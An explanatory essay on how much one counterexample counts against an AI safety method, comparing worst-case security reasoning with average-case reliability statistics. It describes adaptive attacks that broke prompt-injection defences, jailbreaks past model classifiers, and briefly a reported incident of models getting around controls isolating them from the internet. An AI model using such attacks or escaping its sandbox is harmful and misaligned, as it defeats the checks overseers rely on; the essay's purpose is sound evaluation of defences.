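# What one counterexample shows about an AI safety method: worst-case and average-case readings

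## What does it mean for one counterexample to count against a safety method?

A safety method is any technique for preventing or detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, training that makes a model refuse them, and tests that a developer runs before release. Developers report that such methods work, and other people then try to break them, often successfully. People disagree about what a single success proves, and each side follows the practice of an older discipline. In computer security, a defence counts as broken if one attacker can beat it. Reliability engineers, who work on systems such as aircraft and power stations, expect occasional failures and ask how often they happen.

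A case from June 2026 shows how much the two verdicts can differ. Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, with safeguards that restricted its use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amazon found a way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by Friday night the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the shutdown covered all customers.

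One reading of this episode is that the safeguards failed, because they were meant to withhold a certain kind of help and somebody got it. Anthropic disagreed, arguing in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a commercial model. (A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards.) Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of attempted attacks by government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff, none of which had produced a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a whole range of forbidden requests. The government's reasoning is harder to reconstruct, since Anthropic said it had received no detailed written case for the order.

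Fable 5 came back about two weeks later. By then, The Decoder reported, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. This fix can also be judged either way, because the rate is very good but the same technique could still get through on a later try.

### Attacks, constructions and incidents

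A counterexample, in what follows, is one demonstrated case in which a safety method fails. The word covers some rather different events.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates (the fraction of attempts that succeed) near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the team chose and tuned an attack that seemed likely to work, using automated search, machine learning or people. More than 500 people took part in a red-teaming competition, an organised attempt to break the defences. The success rate rose above 90 percent against most of the 12. Two of the defences are meant to keep a model from following commands that an outsider has hidden in a document or message. A standard, fixed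 set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while the team's adapted search succeeded against the same two defences more than 95 percent of the time.

A constructed failure is one that researchers produce on purpose, often by building the system that fails. A team might train a model to behave well whenever it recognises a test, and then see whether the usual tests catch it. If the tests miss it, the team has shown that such a model can pass them, but not that ordinary training ever produces one, as critics of the result will usually point out.

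Some counterexamples are incidents in real use rather than deliberate demonstrations. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, models trying to solve internal security evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, although nobody had intended them to. An incident shows that a failure can happen under working conditions, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many uses went by without trouble.

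### What did the developer claim?

Whether a counterexample refutes anything depends first on the safety claim, which is the statement the method is supposed to support and the conditions under which it should hold. Those conditions include a threat model, a description of who or what may cause a failure and the knowledge, access and resources they may have.

The claim "this method never fails under conditions C" is universal, so one failure under C makes it false, however many successes came before. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, an idea he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He considers a 99.9 percent score less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed, because those are the cases the claim has to rule out.

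People then tend to argue about whether the failure was inside C. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, and separately from Amazon's finding, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he said was a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, but that the strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. This reply is fair if the safety claim was about the classifiers, but weaker if a reader took the claim to be that Fable 5 will not discuss such things.

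Anthropic later published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. They should stop the model from writing ransomware or exploits, and from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. They should not stop it from finding more ordinary vulnerabilities, so a demonstration in which Fable 5 finds one is not a counterexample. A list like this makes a claim testable if it exists before the break. Anthropic published this one after the June dispute, when it already knew which break the list had to account for.

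Other claims allow for some failures, such as the claim that a method fails at a rate of at most one in N uses. If the true rate is exactly one in N, a run of N uses will contain at least one failure about 63 percent of the time. So a failure counts against the claim only if it comes surprisingly early or if there are other failures too.

A developer may also claim that a break requires at least some amount E of money, time or skill. Only a break that requires less than E makes this claim false. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported its results in roughly this form in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found one for under $300 in each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI says the higher figure does not certify safety, since it covers only the attacks the testers ran.

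Whether an attack counts as a counterexample can depend on small differences in wording. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for one that consistently works on a majority of them. An attack that reliably works on 60 percent of requests would therefore refute "there is no universal jailbreak" under the second definition but not the first.

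Results in the same paper can be used to test all three forms of claim. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, paid people to attack a classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it. In 226,000 queries, the attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. One of the two worked on all eight, and its discoverer reported working on it for 100 hours. That attack disproves the claim that no attack gets detailed answers to all eight questions. The results are consistent with the claim that there is at most one high-risk vulnerability per 100,000 attacking queries, since the observed rate is about one in 113,000. They are also consistent with the claim that an attack on all eight takes at least 50 hours to find, but not with a claim of at least 150 hours. The observed rate comes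 from people who were trying to break the classifier, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet a failure.

### The two readings as formulas

The worst-case and average-case readings both start from P(failure | *x*), the chance that the method fails on an input *x*, such as a request or a whole conversation. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

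The worst-case reading judges a method by the most damaging case that the stated conditions allow. If all failures do equal damage, that is

$$W = \max_{x \in A} P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

where *A* is the set of inputs that the threat model allows. The average-case reading judges the method by how often it fails over the cases that people expect in use:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[P(\text{failure} \mid x)\right] = \sum_x D(x)\, P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

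Here *D* is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in real use. When some failures do more damage than others, expected damage replaces the probability in both formulas.

A method that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, provided that all the inputs that occur in real use lie inside *A*. Suppose that *W* is one in a million. Then no allowed input fails more often than that, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so *R* is at most *W*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, argued in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that if an adversary who is trying to cause a failure cannot do it, randomness alone will not do it either. But if 2 percent of real inputs arrive in a language that the threat model left out, *W* does not bound the failure rate on those inputs.

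A small *R* does not imply a small worst-case failure rate, because some rare inputs may still fail every time. The gap between the average and the worst case can be wide even without an attacker. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured how often models chose clinically dangerous answers to a set of medical questions. Without reference material, the average rate was 12 percent. Several questions had rates above 60 percent, even averaged over conditions in which the models were given supporting evidence.

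Suppose someone finds a counterexample, an input *x\** on which the method fails with probability *q*. Then *W* is at least *q*, but *R* is only guaranteed to be at least *D*(*x\**) times *q*, and *D*(*x\**) may be one in a billion or unknown.

Neither *W* nor *R* is easy to measure directly. Navaie points out that the range of possible inputs to a capable AI system has no practical limit. No finite set of tests can cover that range, so testing can only give a lower bound on *W*. The accuracy of an estimate of *R* depends on how closely the test inputs match *D*. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a developer may test a system on thousands or millions of inputs before it receives billions. If the test set lacks a rare kind of input, a forecast of the worst failures can be inaccurate.

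### A filter with ten gaps

*R* and *W* can both be correct for the same filter even when they are far apart. Suppose a filter is meant to block one forbidden request, which can be phrased in 1,000,000 ways. The filter is deterministic and catches all but 10 of the phrasings. A user who picks a phrasing at random gets past it with probability 10 in 1,000,000, so *R* is 0.00001. An attacker who has found one of the 10 missed phrasings gets past it every time, so *W* is 1.

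An operator can use the average to estimate the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to language models. If a million such requests come in each day, the operator should expect about ten failures. But this estimate assumes that users choose evenly among the phrasings. If one user in a thousand favours one of the ten failing phrasings, the failure rate is a hundred times higher.

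An attacker who knows nothing about the gaps and tries phrasings at random, without repeating any, needs about 91,000 attempts on average to find one. At one cent per attempt, that is roughly 900 dollars, so a claim that the first break costs at least 500 dollars would hold for this attacker on average, though a lucky one would pay less. After that, each use of the gap costs only a cent, for him or for anyone he tells.

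Real systems can look much like this. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's testers Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent harmful requests to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model blocked every direct request. A jailbreak already published for an earlier DeepSeek model then succeeded every time and took about 15 minutes of effort. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got harmful help from another Chinese model on 0.3 percent of direct requests, and on up to 99.4 percent when they used the same short text each time.

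A strategic failure is one chosen by an agent, human or AI model, that takes the defence into account, as when an attacker returns to a known gap. A non-strategic failure is one that no agent chose, as when a user comes across a gap by accident. It may be an error, or a habit that a model wrongly carries over from training into a new situation. Optimisation pressure is a search or training process that favours inputs or behaviours that defeat a check, without anyone intending it to.

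Suppose the operator connects the filter to a second program, which rewords blocked requests and learns from whichever wordings get an answer. Nobody has told it to beat the filter, but its training rewards only wordings that fall in the ten gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an error which looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the behaviour that optimisation arrives at. The filter's failure rate would start at one in 100,000 and rise as the program learned.

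## Why do security researchers treat one successful attack as a refutation?

An attacker who knows how a filter works can deliberately look for its gaps, and cryptographers have long assumed that someone will. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as requiring a system that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key, which users can easily change, should have to stay secret. Claude Shannon later stated the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". A designer who accepts this cannot dismiss an attack by saying that the attacker knew too much about the defence.

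Modern cryptographers define security in terms of what an attacker can achieve. According to the textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023), a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The definition limits the attacker's powers, such as computing time, but assumes nothing about how the attacker will use them. The reason, according to Goldreich's *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (2019), is that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try something the designer did not foresee. So a single successful attack within the stated limits shows that a scheme is insecure.

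Probability still has a place in these definitions. In a common version, a scheme is secure for a computing time *T* and a probability *ε* if

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}:\ \text{time}(\mathcal{A}) \le T} P(\mathcal{A} \text{ breaks the scheme}) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ ranges over all attackers who compute for at most *T*. Goldreich asks for a success probability so small that the attack will almost certainly still fail after any feasible number of repetitions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a trillion, a billion attempts give the attacker about one chance in a thousand. When a filter fails once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts will get past it with a probability above 99 percent. Cryptographers can therefore tolerate some chance of failure, but not one that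 a patient attacker can use.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, exchanges of roughly two to five messages by which machines identify each other or agree on a key. An opponent who controls the network can change any message, so the designer is in effect programming a computer that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Anderson and Needham call this Satan's computer, and contrast it with the more common problem of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident.

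The security writer Bruce Schneier described this way of thinking in *The Security Mindset* in 2008. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. He was interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this mindset to AI. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue about why secure software is hard to build, and its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, turns to new kinds of system under "potentially adverse optimization pressures". Arbital's *AI safety mindset* contains his direct comparison between security and AI. A bridge builder, he argues there,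 needs to find one design that stands. A security designer needs one that survives every attack the opponent can think of:

$$\exists d\ \text{stands}(d) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists d\ \forall a\ \text{survives}(d, a)$$

Nobody can try every attack, so surviving the attacks tried so far is only probabilistic evidence that a design is secure. Yudkowsky advises designers to presume that each new scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. He expects AI to need the same caution because a powerful system may find ways to score well on its objective that its designers missed. A commenter on the page objected that he often reasons this way where no intelligent adversary exists yet.

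### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues applied the security standard to language models in October 2025. They criticised developers for testing defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. They used four kinds of attack themselves. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would help the attacker. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for progress. In the search method, a language model writes variations on promising earlier attempts. In the fourth kind, people wrote the attacks, competing for 20,000 dollars in prizes.

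The 12 defences also fall into four groups:

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
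| Tests that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested, and 95% |

A fixed set of attacks had beaten Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 percent of the time. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MetaSecAlign fell almost as far as these two defences, with the attack success rate rising from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. The team checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled.

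Many of these percentages count scenarios rather than attempts. For defences that protect AI agents, the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the reported figure is a break rate, the share of scenarios where the search found at least one working attack. The figure for fixed attacks comes from a single standard template, so some of the rise may reflect extra tries rather than better attacks. A real attacker can usually try again too, so the higher figure is still more relevant to security.

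The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show how little a fixed test can reveal. The standard attack never worked on it, even with no added defence, but the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. With a defence added, the search's success rate ranged from 47 to 81 percent, well below the rates for most other models. The team expected a larger search budget to raise these rates, but did not show that it would.

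The human attackers did better than the search. They beat all 40 challenges in the competition. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, the best participant in 75 percent, and the participants together in all 29.

### What the test assumes about budget and access

All four methods follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes attacks, scores them, keeps the best candidates and updates them. The team holds that a defence which fails against "any adaptive instantiation" of this loop "cannot be considered robust". A defence that stops three of the methods but fails against the fourth therefore does not count as robust. The team aimed only to find out whether a defence is effective, "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense".

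Both choices assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are secure because an attack would need more computation than anyone has, but they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Their verdicts therefore apply to a well-funded attacker and could be too harsh on a defence that only has to stop hobbyists. The assumption of plentiful computing power probably made little difference to most of the verdicts, because when the search succeeded against a defended agent, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model.

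The rule also assumes that the attacker may know a lot about the defence, and the tests differed in how much information they gave the attacker. The search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a commercial product might never see. The team also measured how much inside knowledge helped against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. The search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without details of how MELON worked and in 95 percent with full details, so MELON failed in most cases even without Kerckhoffs's assumption. Participants in the competition also found ways through, though they did not know whether a defence was present.

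### Evaluations since then

A year later, the results looked much the same for agents that operate websites. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against pop-ups that looked harmless but led to a page or file controlled by the attacker. The 360 test pages imitated ten real websites. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in page, before any alarm.

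The attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see its internal parameters, and had at most ten rounds of queries in which to adapt. Even with this much smaller budget, the attacks succeeded 91.87 percent of the time on average across ten defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99 percent across 11 configurations for agents that also read the page's code. If every configuration counts equally in these averages, none can have stopped every attack, and at most one in each group can have stopped at least half.

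Some defences have done better against human attackers. Cunningham and colleagues tested a classifier in 2026 and found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. That counts as a break under the rule Nasr and colleagues use, but such breaks were much rarer than those their search found in 12 defences.

Nasr and colleagues did not test the designs with the strongest case for resisting attack. In a "plan-then-execute" system such as CaMeL, the agent makes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in that text cannot add a step. The team left these systems out because its attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But these systems work only for a limited set of tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do. The team suggested testing them on tasks of that kind, where the untrusted text can influence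 the plan.

### The attacker selects the weak point

One argument for the security view is that an attacker looks for what Goldreich calls "untypical" states rather than sampling a system's behaviour at random, so good performance in typical states gives little reassurance. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of money encoded on each token but not the tariff. Even though the protection on the amount worked, people could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per unit, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

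The argument assumes that the attacker can find the weak point, but sometimes nobody does for a long time. Researchers took 12 years to notice a serious flaw in one well-known protocol, and 17 years to notice one in a protocol that Needham helped design. A flaw may do no harm in that time. The language-model defences differ because a successful search for a weak point typically needed at most about a hundred queries.

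Anderson and Needham observe that many systems in use had encryption that a wealthy opponent could break, but real attackers rarely bothered because blunders in design and management offered an easier way in. A break in one component may therefore matter less than it seems if attackers already have an easier route. This makes a laboratory break a less reliable forecast of what attackers will do, but the easier route is itself a weakness in the system.

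### A working attack can be copied

A second argument is that an attack may take skill to find but almost none to repeat. Anderson and Needham describe a criminal who found that he could change the account number on his bank card and withdraw a stranger's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to stop its cash machines from working offline. Similarly, someone with a valid satellite television card could post a record of its messages on the internet, and others could use that record to decode programmes they had taped.

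Attacks on AI systems can also spread from one system to another. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The trained program won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, and the same exploit worked on two other Go programs. Zhang and colleagues found that pages that had fooled one web agent could fool others without further adaptation.

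Some breaks are much easier to copy than others. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran looked for a new attack in each scenario, so a break rate of 95 percent means that someone with the search program can usually find a text that works, not that one text works in 95 percent of scenarios. Other people can copy the program, but each of them then has to run it. A universal jailbreak is more worrying in this respect because the text itself can be reused. Some attacks also require something hard to get every time. One that Anderson and Needham describe works only if the attacker steals a victim's smartcard, which limits how far it can spread.

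### Patching one attack rarely stops the next

Developers usually respond to a break by blocking it. Security researchers doubt that this solves much, and the history of image recognition supports their doubt. Since about 2013, researchers have tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers in ten years but saw very limited progress. As a demonstration, he attacked a defence published at a leading security conference, whose classifier was right 92 percent of the time on ordinary images. Changing one character in the attack code cut its accuracy under attack to 5 percent.

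Carlini also helped lead the 2025 study, in which the defences trained on known attacks did no better than the rest. Anderson and Needham had a similar experience with a protocol for proving a user's identity. One of them had proposed repairing it by adding a name to its last message. An attacker could still get around the repair by luring the user into logging on to the wrong machine, so the protocol needed a second name.

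Even so, successive patches do improve security in some fields. The FAR.AI essay concedes that ordinary software has become notably more secure over time, enough that most attackers cannot find a way to take over a major operating system remotely. It also reports that work on image classifiers has made attacks harder, though far from impossible. The outcome seems to depend on whether a patch removes the underlying weakness or only blocks the known attack. The names that Anderson and Needham added to protocols addressed a general weakness, which was that messages did not state whom they concerned. For image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues credit only training that keeps searching for new attacks, and even that protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

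### A break can expose an error in the reasoning

The fourth argument is that a failure can show that a system is designed wrong, even if the failure never happens again. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that people should fear a strange special case because "it reveals that we're using the wrong algorithm". He imagines a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. He says NASA's engineers would fix the fault even if the planets might never line up during the mission, because correct software should not crash at all. For a similar reason, the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw.

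Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's task on the theory that attacks work by distracting the model from that task. But one successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the task required. Reminding the model of the task could not help against this, so one example was enough to show why the theory was incomplete.

The error may also lie outside the method. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* describes encryption schemes that cryptographers had proved secure and engineers then put on smartcards. An attacker could work out the secret key by measuring how much power a card used. The proof was correct, but its definition of an attacker did not include someone with a power meter. The attack therefore refuted the claim that the cards were secure, but not the mathematical claim. The same scheme could still be suitable for a computer whose power use nobody can observe.

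This argument is also weaker for a method with little theory behind it. If a developer trains a detector on examples and reports only that it catches 98 percent of attacks in a test set, a missed attack does not contradict any reasoning. It may still show that the test set was too narrow, which Nasr and colleagues think is the usual problem.

### Does "not robust" mean "useless"?

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop many less determined ones. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and can be a useful, limited part of a larger defence. Their competition results support this objection more than their headline figures do. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of participants' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4 percent succeeded against MELON. If attempts were independent and equally likely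 to succeed, an attacker would need about 6 for an even chance of success without a defence and about 173 against MELON.

Other defences did not show the same benefit. In a task with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded 28.8 percent of the time without Spotlighting and 43.7 percent with it. These figures do not support the idea that any defence is better than none. They are also too limited to show that Spotlighting makes a model easier to attack, because the participants varied in skill and each comparison covers one task.

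To a security researcher, the 173 attempts in the MELON result are not many, because a patient person can make them and a program can make them quickly. Attackers who give up after a few tries also probably have the least at stake, so a defence may stop most attackers and still let through those who do the most damage. How much the extra effort should count depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and what the attacker stands to gain.

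Weak defences can also do harm. In the 2025 study, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of its ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39 percent with either the Protect AI detector or PIGuard. The search still broke the two detectors in 90 and 71 percent of scenarios, respectively. Nasr and colleagues warn that without strong evaluation tools, researchers and practitioners may build and deploy defences that only appear robust. A developer could avoid giving that false impression by claiming only that a detector turns away casual attackers, and a break by a well-funded team would not refute that claim. But most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, which a reader could easily take to cover determined attackers too.

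## How does reliability engineering count a single failure?

Reliability engineers commonly define software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this definition to language models. Because the definition includes the environment, a program may be reliable for one user but fail often for another with different habits. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about language models.

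Software can have a probability of failure even though programs do not wear out. A program that fails on a certain input will usually fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) attributes the randomness to the inputs, because nobody knows when one that triggers a fault will next arrive. Language models are also partly random themselves, but uncertainty about the inputs remains.

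Some systems act only in an emergency. For these, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn occasion when it has to act. They estimate it through operational testing, running the system on test cases with the same statistical mix as real use.

### A test for a reactor protection system

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, work through the case of software that served as a nuclear reactor's main protection system. A demand was a set of sensor readings that required the system to shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state. The design target was a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. This is modest for a nuclear plant, but the plant had other lines of defence, including a simple backup system without software.

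The licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, but the utility company also volunteered a statistical demonstration, using a simulator that could produce realistic demands. It planned to run 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the number needed for 99 percent confidence that the true probability of failure per demand was below 0.001.

That number comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure on demand. If the demands are independent, the chance of *r* failures in *n* demands is

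$$P(r \mid p) = \binom{n}{r} p^r (1-p)^{n-r}$$

Littlewood and Wright use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of *p*, and updates it as results come in. They choose a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the formula above, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives a Beta distribution:

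$$f(p \mid r, n) = \frac{p^r (1-p)^{n-r}}{B(r+1,\ n-r+1)}$$

Here *B* is the Beta function, which does the rescaling. If there are no failures, adding up the probability between 0 and 0.001 gives

$$P(p < 0.001 \mid 0 \text{ failures in } n) = 1 - 0.999^{\,n+1}$$

This first reaches 0.99 when *n* is 4,602. Classical statistics, which uses no prior, gives 4,603.

With one failure among *N* demands, the same calculation gives

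$$P(p < 0.001 \mid 1 \text{ failure in } N) = 1 - 0.999^{\,N+1} - (N+1)(0.001)(0.999)^{N}$$

and *N* has to be 6,635. So the first failure costs 2,033 extra demands. Two failures bring the total to 8,402, and nine bring it to 18,778.

Only the totals matter in this model, not the order of the results. A failure early in the test therefore leaves more work to do than a late one:

| First failure on demand | Further failure-free demands required |
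|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

By the same formulas, an observer who has seen 999 successes is 63 percent confident that *p* is below 0.001, and a failure on the next demand cuts that confidence to 26 percent. After 4,601 successes, a failure cuts that confidence only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

### The known fault still has to go

A failure would end the test, and the company would have to find and remove the fault before starting another. Littlewood and Wright explain that a safety-critical system could not receive a licence while it contained a known fault, even if the statistics showed that it met its target. The regulator would therefore not have accepted a test that continued to 6,635 demands after one failure, although an average-case reading might seem to allow it.

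The open question was how long the next test should be. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This discards the software's earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor workmanship or an overly complicated design. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the Beta calculation requires 5,635 further successes, while the proposal requires about 4,600.

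Repeating the same test also gives a poor system many opportunities to pass by chance. Suppose *p* is exactly 0.001 and no repair changes it. The system passes about one test in a hundred, so a company that kept trying would have an even chance of passing within 69 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a prediction, such as a 99 percent chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Being 99 percent confident that *p* is below 0.001 leaves a 1 percent chance that it is higher, perhaps much higher, and doesn't give the probability that the system will get through a year without failing. Meeting the predictive target also takes 4,602 demands if there are no failures. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229. Even if that failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the second test has to be longer than the first, at 4,627 demands.

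Their rules do not count the repair as an improvement, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure rate. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those would hardly change the reliability. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model leaves out this possibility, so it is not cautious enough in that respect.

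In a recent aviation case, a software change added a fault and a regulator acted on a single event. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue pitched down without a command from the crew. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), the autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost only a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer as a possible cause. EASA says a software update had made the computer susceptible to this malfunction.

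The agency reasoned from the worst case, in which a similar movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. In November 2025 it ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed short repositioning flights without passengers. NDTV reported that the order covered up to 6,000 aircraft, about half the global fleet. The directive contains no estimate of how often the malfunction would recur.

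### One failure against a very strict claim

A claim of one failure in 1,000 can survive a failure if enough successes surround it. A much stricter claim may not. Suppose a developer says that a filter fails on at most one in a million random inputs, and someone tests it on 1,000 inputs drawn from real use. If the claim is true, then

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001$$

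So if a failure occurs, either the claim is false or an event with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance has happened. This bound holds even if the inputs aren't independent, as long as each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure.

How much the failure should lower confidence in the developer's claim depends on the alternatives. Suppose the trials are independent and the only alternative is that the filter fails on an average of one in 1,000 inputs. Under that alternative, the probability of exactly one failure in 1,000 trials is about 37 percent, roughly 370 times the probability under the claimed rate of one in a million. An observer who was 99 percent sure of the claim before the trials should now be about 21 percent sure.

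In some cases a single failure can permanently destroy confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when to intervene in a driverless car. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify a complete prior, so the paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior that fits what the assessor knows and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would produce.

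If a prior implies that a good enough monitor never raises false alarms, a single false alarm proves that the monitor is not good enough, and no number of later successes can restore confidence in it. This conclusion is as final as a break in cryptography, even though it comes from a statistical calculation.

The result is less drastic if the assessor has evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make both kinds of error. If one failure follows about 900 billion successes, the assessor would need roughly 10 trillion more successes to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor whose records do not show which kind of error occurred would require only about a thousandth as many, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerously optimistic. A log that records only "one failure" may therefore be too vague to show how serious the failure was.

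### Why an attacker's trial does not fit the calculation

The one-in-a-million calculation is valid only if the 1,000 inputs are drawn at random from real use. Suppose instead that a skilled attacker chose them while searching for a weak point. The attacker may be almost certain to find a failure whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million, because failing inputs exist in both cases. Finding one would then be very weak evidence about which rate is correct. Littlewood's account of software failure helps explain this, because it attributes the randomness to which input arrives next, and here the attacker chooses the inputs.

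The filter with ten gaps in a million phrasings would pass a test of 4,602 random phrasings without a failure about 95 percent of the time. The tester would correctly conclude that the filter fails on less than one random phrasing in 1,000. The test would not support any claim about an attacker who knows one of the gaps, and such an attacker's success would not refute the claim about random phrasings.

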